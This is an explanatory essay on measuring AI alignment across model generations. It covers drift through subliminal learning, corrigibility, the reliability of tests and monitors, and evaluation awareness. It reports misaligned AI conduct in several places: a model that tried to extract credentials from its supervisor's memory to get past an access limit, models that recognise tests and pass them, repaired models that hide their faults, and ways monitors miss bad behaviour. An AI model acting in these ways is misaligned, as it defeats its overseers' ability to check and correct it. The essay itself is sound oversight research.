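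Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on conditions that many training runs may not meet. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to them. A higher rank allows more complicated adjustments. Before this training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves did so in 50.4% at rank 32, 22% at rank 256 and about 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

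The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in half of its answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but the original team got its most reliable results with OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI has not disclosed.

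The teacher and student also usually have to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated models. A company may therefore prevent this transfer by training a new model from scratch instead of updating the existing one. That may not be enough if the training data is ordinary language, since other researchers have reported transfer through text between models with different architectures.

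### What repeated copying does

Long before these experiments, the usual worry about training models on model-written data was that they would lose abilities. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually degenerate, which researchers call model collapse. Random sampling is enough to start this loss. If a phrase appears once in every 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase will probably never produce it, so its successors cannot learn it either.

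Later work found that developers can prevent this by keeping real data in each model's training data. The phrase stays in the original text, so each new model gets another chance to learn it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, cite several papers that support this remedy, and Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that no practical system has to run on its own output alone. Nobody has established how little outside data is enough. Model collapse is therefore manageable, but it is a different danger from a change in a model's values, which can happen while the model keeps all its abilities. Real data does not necessarily correct a fault in what developers reward.

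A trait can survive repeated copying even as it fades. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each one write 30,000 number sequences. They kept the sequences that contained only digits and punctuation, and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model. Each new copy wrote the numbers used to train the next.

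Every generation answered the same 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. After the large first drop, the growth factor stayed below 1 but rose over the chain, with each generation keeping about 86% of the previous one's rate early on and about 93% later. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

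Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal signals had moved from the original model's, in the direction that teachers from the other chains had moved. By the tenth generation this measure was still about 57% of the teacher's value, so it had faded much less than the behaviour. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the measure stayed positive on all 20 questions. The researchers then took the difference between a tenth-generation student's signals and the original model's and added it to the original model, which then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers under the same conditions. The student therefore still had the preference in some form, even though it had stopped expressing it.

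These chains favoured transmission. The researchers chose two of the three because an unusually large share of the teachers' output passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that seemed to prefer owls equally strongly, and a separate chain that started with very little usable data transmitted nothing. The experiment shows that a trait can last for ten generations, but not how often one would.

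### When training keeps pushing

Roe and colleagues tested more traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, cynicism about people and a superstitious belief in luck. For each trait, they trained a model to show it, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. A separate model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting model's in the fourth round or later.

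When each new model started from the original one and learned to imitate its predecessor, traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments where models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes could stop the growth. Belief in luck grew when the researchers started with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. They also took a run where a trait had grown and repeated it ten times with the same starting model but different random choices. The trait did not grow in any of the repeats, though sycophancy grew in five of ten attempts at a similar run. Where traits did grow, the writing usually deteriorated enough that somebody would notice, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

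Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers to the same question, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as better and the original model's as worse, as might happen if users kept preferring whatever they had grown used to. They continued training from the latest model instead of starting again. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, in some cases until they reached an extreme. The answers stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short.

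When the researchers restarted from the original model before each round, the growth almost always vanished. In the one setting where a trait still grew, the growth stopped after the second round. Restarting helps because imitation passes on only part of a deviation. If imitation preserves 90% of the deviation and each round of training adds 1 unit, the deviation levels off at 10 units. If developers instead continue from the latest model and preserve all of the deviation, it rises by 1 unit every generation without limit.

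This kind of growth adds a steady amount each generation, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that deviations multiply. Roe and colleagues' results fit either pattern, because the scores stop at 100 and so can't show how a trait would have kept growing. Steady growth gives developers much more warning than multiplication does.

The researchers used small datasets, short conversations and only 12 test questions per trait, so their numbers may not carry over to frontier models. Earlier work is also less reassuring. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a political bias grew when GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on political articles it had written. But the newer results are plausible, because imperfect copying weakens a trait, while a reward that favours the trait in every round strengthens it. Companies often update their models on new ratings from users, so they have reason to watch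 for traits that users like too much, such as flattery.

### How far SAHOO can answer the question

SAHOO, the automatic stopping rule described earlier, is one of the few attempts to monitor drift during self-improvement. Its results look reassuring. The drift index rose in the early rounds but levelled off between the third and fifth. The trend was flat or falling on 121 of the 189 tasks and rising on the other 68.

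Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold using 18 tasks with three rounds each, or 54 observations (another passage in the paper gives six tasks). People marked which answers had drifted substantially, and the researchers chose the threshold that best matched those labels. They then applied it to runs of up to 20 rounds. If later drift looks different from early drift, a threshold based on three rounds may miss it.

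The index compares each answer with the model's first one, and changes in meaning carry the most weight, at 38%. An answer that goes from wrong to right also changes its meaning, so the index cannot by itself distinguish improvement from drift. It also uses the starting model as its standard. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a model misaligned from the start could therefore pass without a warning.

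The experiment differs greatly from building successive frontier models, since the researchers only prompted one model with 8 billion parameters and trained no successor. They also did not test the model without the safeguards, so the results cannot show whether the safeguards were the reason drift stayed low.

### Whether corrigible models keep their successors corrigible

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the best-known argument that errors could shrink on their own. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he argued that an AI which wants to help people stay in control would also want them to find and fix its faults. It would tell them about problems it noticed and try to build successors that were at least as willing to accept correction. A roughly corrigible system would therefore become more corrigible over time. Christiano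 called this a "broad basin of attraction", which is the same idea as Clymer's ball in a bowl.

The worked example can illustrate such a basin. Suppose deviations grow by 30% per generation, and a model that is further off target resists correction more. Developers can remove 40% of the deviation from a fully cooperative model, 30% from one that is 1 unit off, and 20% from one that is 2 units off. After one generation, a model that starts 1 unit off is 0.91 units off and keeps improving, while one that starts 2 units off is 2.08 units off and keeps getting worse. The edge of the basin is about 1.7 units from the target. Christiano's argument works only if this edge is far enough out that developers can start inside it without aiming precisely.

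Yudkowsky expects the opposite. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because a system that pursues almost any goal can achieve less of it after people switch it off. On this view, a more capable successor would see more clearly why it should resist shutdown, so a small gap in corrigibility would widen with each generation. Christiano would reply that a system that aims to help its overseers has no such reason to resist. They therefore disagree about whether training can produce that aim, and whether it would survive as models become more capable.

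Even a model with the right aim might not be able to pass it on, because it would face the same unsolved alignment problem as its developers. The copying experiments are another reason for caution, because imitation can weaken good dispositions as well as bad ones. In Vo and colleagues' chains, the students drifted back towards the original model, which happened to have no preference for owls. Such drift makes the process safer only if the original model was safe. If developers had trained the first model to accept shutdown, its successors would have drifted back towards whatever the model did before that training.

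No experiment has yet tested Christiano's claim directly. Researchers could train a model to accept correction, have it create the training data for a successor, and repeat this for several generations, using ControlBench to measure how often each model obeys an order to stop. Comparing the results with those from a chain whose first model lacked this training would show whether corrigible models preserve the disposition better than copying alone would predict.

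### A fault that spread through released models

The clearest example from real model generations is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Its use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the habit developed without the failed test or sudden change in a training measure that usually points to a bug. It became hard to miss only across several generations.

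OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. One of the reward signals used to train it favoured metaphors about creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

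The habit also spread to answers that did not use the Nerdy personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI says later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it picked up the habit too. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

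This resembles Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, since a reward kept pushing in one direction while models' outputs fed into later training. The figures do not show how much the reward and the recycled outputs each contributed. The case does show that a flawed measure can spread an unintended trait across several commercial models at a company that was not looking for it. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a slight tendency to overrate safety evidence could spread in the same way, and a word search would not find it.

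For more serious traits, the evidence from frontier models covers only single steps from one model to another, such as Claude Sonnet 5's training of an early version of Opus 4.8. So far, only argument supports the claims that a bias in choosing research questions passes from model to model and that alignment research will fall further behind with each generation. Companies could start to test these claims by running the same evaluations on every model they release and publishing how much each result changed. They would also have to keep some of those evaluations out of training.

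## What a monitoring result needs before it can be interpreted

A company that ran the same evaluations on every model would end up with a series of readings. Each reading is a fact about how a model behaved in a test, but developers want to know something else, such as whether the model is safe to put to work on its successor. To get from one to the other, they have to compare two chances: how likely the reading would be if the model were misaligned, and how likely it would be if the model were aligned. If both kinds of model would pass a test equally often, a pass tells developers nothing. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

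odds of misalignment after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if misaligned ÷ chance of the result if aligned)

### First illustration: clean results

The numbers in this illustration and the two that follow are invented. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. Their test detects 95% of misaligned models and raises a false alarm on 1% of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be misaligned, and 5 of those would pass. Of the 900 aligned models, 891 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 5 in 896 chance of being misaligned, or about 0.56%. If it also passes a second, independent test with the same error rates, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

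Now suppose that 20% of misaligned models would pass every test of this kind, perhaps because they recognise tests and behave well in them, and that the tests still detect 95% of the rest. Two clean results now leave a 2.2% chance of misalignment, nearly 80 times the earlier figure. After ten clean results the chance rises slightly, to about 2.4%, because aligned models occasionally set off a false alarm and the misaligned models that pass every test never do. Developers who measured their detection rate only on misaligned models they had caught would find 95% whether or not such undetectable models existed.

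Other faults in the tests also raise the figure:

| What is true of the two tests | Chance that a model which passes both is misaligned |
|---|---|
| They work as the developers believe | 0.03% |
| The second test misses exactly the models the first one misses, and repeats its false alarms | 0.56% |
| 20% of misaligned models pass every test | 2.2% |
| They detect only 50% of misaligned models of this generation | 2.8% |

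The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about how likely the model is to be misaligned. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate of misalignment would end up at about 0.25% if the tests worked as believed, and at 17% if a fifth of misaligned models could pass every test.

The 0.03% figure is justified only if several conditions hold, and a result needs one more before it can steer anything:

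- The tests track misalignment itself, not something that resembles it (validity).
- Developers know the miss and false-alarm rates from cases on comparable models where they know the truth (calibration).
- Those rates still hold on a stronger successor (transfer).
- Nobody has optimised the model to pass the tests.
- The tests fail independently of each other.
- Developers have decided beforehand what they will do about each possible result.

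### Measuring the right thing

The first condition is construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) points out that a measurement can be consistent without being valid. For example, a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning, but it can't measure height.

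*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the steps at which validity can be lost. People start with a loose background concept, such as honesty, and turn it into a systematised concept, such as "does not assert what it represents internally as false". Then they build an instrument to measure it, perhaps 200 questions put to the model under pressure. A score of 94% shows how the model did on those questions, but it measures honesty only if each earlier step was sound.

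*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common faults in measurement. In construct under-representation, the test covers only part of the property it is meant to measure, as when an honesty test includes questions about geography but none about the model's own mistakes. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that property affects the score, as when graders give higher marks to fluent answers. The guidelines concern trials of how AI tools affect people's work, but both faults could occur in a test of alignment.

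Validity also depends on the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. A 2016 study found that the software's results agreed closely with ophthalmologists' judgments, which supports a claim about detecting the disease in photographs. Showing that the software would work well in a busy clinic would require testing it there. Likewise, a test in which a model never sabotages a two-hour coding task supports a claim about such tasks, but provides much less evidence about whether the model would design its successor's training honestly.

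A conclusion can depend entirely on how the validity of the evidence is judged. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use. On situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, they found the evidence "weakly implausible", meaning that it weighed slightly against current models having the property. Scoring the same experiments more strictly changed the verdict to "highly implausible", while scoring them generously could change it to "weakly plausible". The raters could not tell how much the models' answers reflected self-knowledge and how much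 they reflected memorised text.

Automated evaluation adds more stages at which a result can lose its intended meaning. One AI may write the test, another grade the answers and a third summarise the grades. *Measurement Without Validity* models how failures compound across such stages. If each of three stages preserved the intended meaning 90% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would do so 73% of the time.

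### Known cases and why they are scarce

To find a test's detection rate, developers need models they already know to be misaligned, and to find its false-alarm rate, they need models they know to be aligned. The makers of the retinopathy software had thousands of photographs and could ask doctors to label them, but alignment researchers have no comparable set of labeled models.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a test's detection rate. A test that catches 19 out of 20 known cases has an observed rate of 95%, but its real rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 75% and nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than one case in twenty, developers would need it to catch 59 known cases out of 59. They can collect that many cases of a mild fault such as flattery in an afternoon. Models that would try to escape human control if they could are harder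 to get, because developers would have to build them or wait for them to appear.

The most direct evidence would come from giving a model a real chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can do this safely, so researchers use proxies. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies and found that none reached high external validity, the standard for generalising to real use. They suggest that responsible research may never reach it for the most dangerous properties. In that case, the missing evidence reflects a limit on what people can test and does not show that the danger is absent.

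Labels can be uncertain even when an experiment is safe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to achieve something by causing a false belief. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the deceiver would do if the other party became suspicious.

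One example from Smith and colleagues is a model trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The researchers say the behaviour alone does not show whether this was a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit that training had strengthened.

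In another example, a benchmark gives the model the role of a secret agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a story, including a description of its character's rigid posture. The benchmark counts this as dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it very often named AI safety researchers. A deception detector that did not flag this answer might have missed a lie, or it might have been right not to flag a piece of fiction.

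One partial substitute is to train "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted fault. But this training shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, so a model organism that lies may only have learned a reflex. Another is to use cases labeled deceptive because the model writes in its chain of thought that it means to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider those labels sound for current models, but a detector calibrated on them might catch only deception that the model puts into words. Its detection rate would still look excellent, as it does in the first illustration when a fifth of misaligned models pass everything.

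Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers. Non-experts could judge work with AI help while experts check their verdicts, or agents could continue a research project whose outcome came after their training data ended. This would measure the error rates of human and AI reviewers but not the detection rate of a test for scheming, so with present methods calibration is easiest for the least serious faults.

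### Whether the rates hold for the next model

Even a well-calibrated test has known rates only for the models it was calibrated on. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* argues that evaluators should first ask whether a measurement is defined for the case at hand. It borrows the idea of overlap from causal inference, where researchers can compare two groups only over the range of cases that both contain. A drug trial with patients aged 20 to 60, for example, gives no direct estimate for a patient aged 85. If a new model has abilities that no calibrated model had, evaluators may have to report that the test gives no detection rate for it.

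Test results do not show whether the detection rate has fallen. In the first illustration, a drop from 95% to 50% raises the remaining chance of misalignment from 0.03% to 2.8%, but developers would see two clean tests in either case. They have reason to expect such drops. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

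A test can also rank models usefully but give the wrong rate for how often they behave a certain way in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Developers can use such a ranking to check whether a retrained model has improved, but they can't get from it the detection rate that the calculation above requires.

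Some changes would invalidate many results at once. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training, for instance to protect its aims. If a model could do this, every study that had assumed models could not would become unreliable in the same generation, including studies that had seemed unrelated.

Developers can check whether a test transfers to a new generation only after the fact. They could set the test's threshold using the first four generations, apply it to the fifth, and compare the result with what later use revealed. Repeating this would show how quickly the test loses accuracy, at least for faults that eventually come to light. Developers would learn little about a generation that differs from its predecessor more than any earlier one did.

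### Goodhart's law

A measure loses accuracy once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. The most obvious case is when developers train a model directly on a test, but optimisation can happen in several other ways.

Choosing the best-scoring of many candidates is enough to inflate the winner's score. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a model that are equally honest, and random variation in an honesty test has a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the best score will score about 5 points above its true level, on average. If the versions' true honesty also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average version will be real. The developers still gain something by choosing it, but they overestimate how much.

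Repairing a model until it passes is more dangerous than discarding it, because a repair can remove the symptom and leave the cause. Suppose that of 100 models, 90 are aligned and pass the tests, 8 have a fault that the tests detect, and 2 have a fault that the tests miss. If developers discard the 8, then 2 of the remaining 92 models are misaligned, or 2.2%. If they retrain the 8 until all of them pass, and half of the repairs only teach the model to hide its fault, then all 100 models pass but 6 are misaligned, so passing is weaker evidence of alignment.

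Companies can also optimise for a measure without intending to. Researchers publish methods that improve familiar benchmarks, managers favour teams whose scores improve, and descriptions of tests end up in training data. Automated research speeds this up, since an agent can try hundreds of methods against a score in the time a person needs for a few. Bowkis and colleagues note that if agents also design the measures, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the later research that optimises for it.

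The usual defence is to keep some measures out of training. Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real reasoning, and monitors would then lose a source of evidence. Keeping measures separate slows Goodhart's law but doesn't stop it. If developers use a protected test to decide which model to release, and retrain whenever a model fails, they are still selecting for models that pass, so the test is most useful the first time they use it.

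### Tests that fail together

In the first illustration, the second clean result reduces the chance of misalignment by a factor of twenty only if the second test can catch models that the first one missed. Agreement between the tests does not show that it can. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that indicators may agree because they share a bias. Their agreement counts as support only if somebody can explain why each one measures the intended property.

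Independence between tests is very hard to demonstrate by experiment. Two independent tests that each miss 5% of misaligned models would both miss 0.25% of them. To confirm a joint miss rate that low with 95% confidence, developers would need to run both tests on about 1,200 known misaligned models without a single joint miss. Instead, they have to argue for independence from how the tests work. A behavioural test and a probe of the model's internal signals are less likely to share a weakness than two sets of written questions, though a fault that makes a model behave well under observation might defeat more than one kind of test. Bowkis and colleagues' point about correlated evidence implies that whole bodies of research can share weaknesses too.

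Safety engineers have worked on combining such evidence for longer than people in any other field. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a small part of a safety case, an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to add to the risk of cyberattacks. Although that part had only seven components, being 95% confident in its conclusion required being about 99.3% confident in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still.

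Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. An argument with several separate lines of support could be more reliable. If two lines each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and either would be enough, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. Shared weaknesses make backup evidence less useful, but they don't weaken an argument that needs every claim, because claims that tend to be true or false together are more likely to all be true than independent ones.

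Barrett and colleagues also separate a claim from the confidence it deserves. If a forecaster's predictions of a sunny day have been wrong one time in twenty, that record supports 95% confidence in the next one. Safety assessments of advanced AI have almost no such record, so Barrett and colleagues recommend asking outsiders to search for flaws in the argument. They also tried using language models as an expert panel to estimate probabilities. This made the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models could repeat the same mistake.

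OpenAI has adopted the safety case as a goal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is again the problem of transfer, since evidence about one model may not apply to a more capable one, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually rely on the same physics from one wing to the next.

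### Second illustration: alarms

Monitors of daily research activity have to find a few bad actions among a very large number of harmless ones, whereas tests of a whole model check whether it has a fault. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts a day, ten of which show seriously bad behaviour. It detects 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. On an average day it flags 9.5 bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 21 people a full working day.

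The number of alarms would also be a poor guide to whether the agents were getting worse. If bad transcripts doubled from ten to twenty a day, the average number of alarms would rise from about 1,010 to 1,019. Random variation alone would move the daily count by about 30.

A second stage of review makes the alarms much more useful. Suppose another reviewer checks the flagged transcripts, catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 19 alarms a day would remain, nearly half of them genuine, and the two stages together would miss one bad transcript in ten. The second stage helps this much only if its reviewer does not make the same mistakes as the first.

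NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the first screen in OpenAI's monitoring accepts false alarms in order to catch more, and that AI reviewers and investigators then examine what it flags. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that the company also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for further review, because it is still assessing whether the screen can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The most sensitive activity, including frontier reinforcement learning, skips the first screen and goes straight to an AI reviewer.

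Random checks of this kind can reveal a monitor's miss rate, but slowly. In the illustration, a 5% sample means reading about 50,000 more transcripts a day. The sample will contain a missed bad transcript about every 40 days if the monitor detects 95% of them, and about every four days if it detects only half. After a few months the developers could tell these two cases apart, provided that whoever reads the sample recognises bad transcripts.

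### Deciding beforehand

A monitoring result affects the research only if somebody acts on it, and a result is easier to explain away when people have not yet agreed on what it means. With fewer than 1% of alarms genuine, the innocent explanation will nearly always be right, and reviewers will get used to accepting it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, described earlier, guards against this by making doubt a reason to stop.

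Smith and colleagues seem to want the opposite, since they think a detector needs evidence behind it before anyone takes a drastic step such as pausing deployment. The difference is mostly in how much harm the response would do. It makes sense to act on an alarm when the chance that it is genuine, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the harm that acting would cause. If an attack would do a thousand times as much damage as pausing one agent, then a 1% chance of an attack easily justifies the pause. Halting a whole training programme might do hundreds of times more damage than pausing one agent, and would need a much more reliable alarm.

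Clean results also need a decision rule. Suppose the company in the first illustration had decided to deploy only models with less than a 1% chance of being misaligned. After two clean tests, that chance would be 0.03% if the tests worked as the company believed, which satisfies the rule, but 2.2% if a fifth of misaligned models could pass every such test, which does not. The decision would depend on the company's assumption about hidden faults, and more tests of the same kind would not help it choose between the assumptions. Writing the rule down in advance at least makes that assumption explicit.

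OpenAI has begun to set such rules for itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's training guidelines also call for thresholds that block progress if a model recognises tests too often. These thresholds take into account how far a result can be trusted as well as the result itself, since a clean result deserves less weight if the model knows it is being tested. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers across the industry should go beyond the first agreed level of capability only if they can show that people can still monitor their models, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Calibration is still necessary under all these rules. For example, the reliability of a threshold on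 test recognition depends on how accurately developers can detect that recognition.

### Third illustration: a sensor that always reads low

Supporters of continual correction could reply that these conditions are too strict. In Millidge's analogy, a driver can manage with a badly marked dial as long as turning it left takes the car left. Perhaps developers only need to know which way a model has strayed, and can learn the rest by correcting it and measuring again.

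A constant error in the measurement is a fair test of this reply. Suppose a test always under-reads the deviation by an amount b. Developers who remove a share k of what they measure leave d − k(d − b) of a deviation d, and growth then multiplies the remainder by g:

next deviation = g × [d − k(d − b)]

The deviation settles at gkb ÷ [1 − g(1 − k)]. With g = 1.3 and k = 0.4, that is 0.52b ÷ 0.22, or about 2.4b. In the earlier example, the test read 0.5 too low, so b was 0.5 and the deviation settled near 1.18. Stronger correction lowers this level, but developers who removed all the deviation they measured would still have a deviation of 1.3b by the next generation. To do much better, they would need a better test.

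So Millidge's reply is partly right. A crude sensor with a constant error b keeps the deviation within limits, and if b is small the result may be good enough. But if b grows by 10% per generation because models get better at passing the test, the deviation eventually grows by 10% per generation too. With the same g and k, a test that shows only a fixed share of the deviation lets it grow without limit if that share is less than about 58%, even though every correction goes in the right direction.

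### When the right sign is enough

Control theorists have worked out how little information a controller needs to keep a growing quantity near its target. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a quantity that grows by a fixed factor g at each step and is then changed by a random disturbance and a correction. In the simplest case, the controller learns only whether the quantity is above or below its target. That is enough if g is below 2, no disturbance ever exceeds a known limit B, and the controller knows at the start how large the deviation could be. At each step, the controller corrects by g/2 times the largest deviation still possible, and the deviation ends up no larger than B ÷ (1 − g/2).

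If new errors are at most 0.1 per generation, that limit is about 0.29 when g = 1.3 and 2 when g = 1.9. If the growth factor g is 2 or more, a controller that sees only the sign of the deviation cannot keep it bounded, and needs at least three distinct readings instead of two.

The method can fail if the assumed starting limit is too low. Suppose developers believe that a model is at most 1 unit off target when it is really 3 units off. They make corrections that suit the smaller figure and reduce them each time, as the method prescribes. Even if no new errors arrive, the deviation grows to 3.25 units after one generation and about 3.7 after two. The sign is correct throughout, but the developers can't tell from it that the deviation is growing. Kostina and colleagues deal with large, rare disturbances by having the controller also check the size of the deviation regularly, and search over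 ever wider ranges if it has exceeded the expected one. One yes-or-no answer per step is still enough, but some of the answers have to be about the deviation's size.

Their result also requires each correction to have the right sign and exactly the intended size, which is more precision than Millidge's dial provides. In the worked example, a correction in the right direction multiplies the deviation by 0.78 per generation, and one in the wrong direction multiplies it by 1.82. Eight right corrections and two wrong ones reduce a deviation of 1 to about 0.45, but seven right and three wrong increase it to 1.06.

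These conditions are realistic for faults that developers can count, such as flattery or ignoring an order to stop. Developers can see whether retraining made the count rise or fall, and they can check its size as often as they want, so steering by rough measurements is reasonable even without a theory of how models work. If a model hides its aims until resistance would succeed, every measurement is zero, so developers can't tell whether retraining is helping or making the problem worse.

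## How well present instruments meet these requirements

AI companies mainly check their models by testing how they behave, reading the reasoning they write, examining their internal signals, and combining several methods in an alignment audit before wide release. Each approach has revealed faults that developers had not expected. But developers have measured detection rates only for faults they can plant or count, so they do not know how often these approaches would miss a model that was hiding its aims.

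### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation and records what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large set of these tests, based on 1,150 instructions that each outlined a situation to explore. Two investigator models, Mythos Preview itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, each worked through all the instructions, producing about 2,300 investigations for every model tested. The investigators talked to the model, often simulated its tools, and scored the transcripts for traits such as deceiving users, flattering them or trying to avoid shutdown.

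Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on nearly every measure and behaved deceptively less than half as often. In a separate test that simulated live computer systems, it took a destructive action 0.3% of the time. Yet Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while staff used the model internally, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

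The tests had not prepared Anthropic for this because they do not imitate long sessions on a computer with network access well. That is a failure of validity, since the tests covered only part of the behaviour that mattered, though the scores may have been accurate for that part. Anthropic thinks the new model was less inclined to misbehave than the old one, but people gave it more to do and it was capable of more damage. If the rate of incidents per task halves while the number of tasks triples and each incident does twice the damage, total damage triples.

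Tests can also miss a behaviour because it is rare. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's completions. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 trials, 2,300 independent trials have only about a 21% chance of including it, and developers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Investigators improve the odds by choosing situations more likely to produce the behaviour, but the rate they find is then a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

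### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Outside testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell real transcripts from imitations made with testing tools. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests where it wasn't asked whether it was being tested, it mentioned the possibility only 12% of the time, so it probably recognised many more tests than it mentioned. The testers saw no attempt to compromise AI safety research in those tests, but warned against relying on that result because the model might have behaved differently if it had believed the opportunity was real.

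Anthropic then checked whether the model recognised tests without saying so. It trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe the internal signals from a single point in a text in ordinary language, a method it calls an activation verbaliser. The researchers removed transcripts that told the model about the test, applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, and graded the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested.

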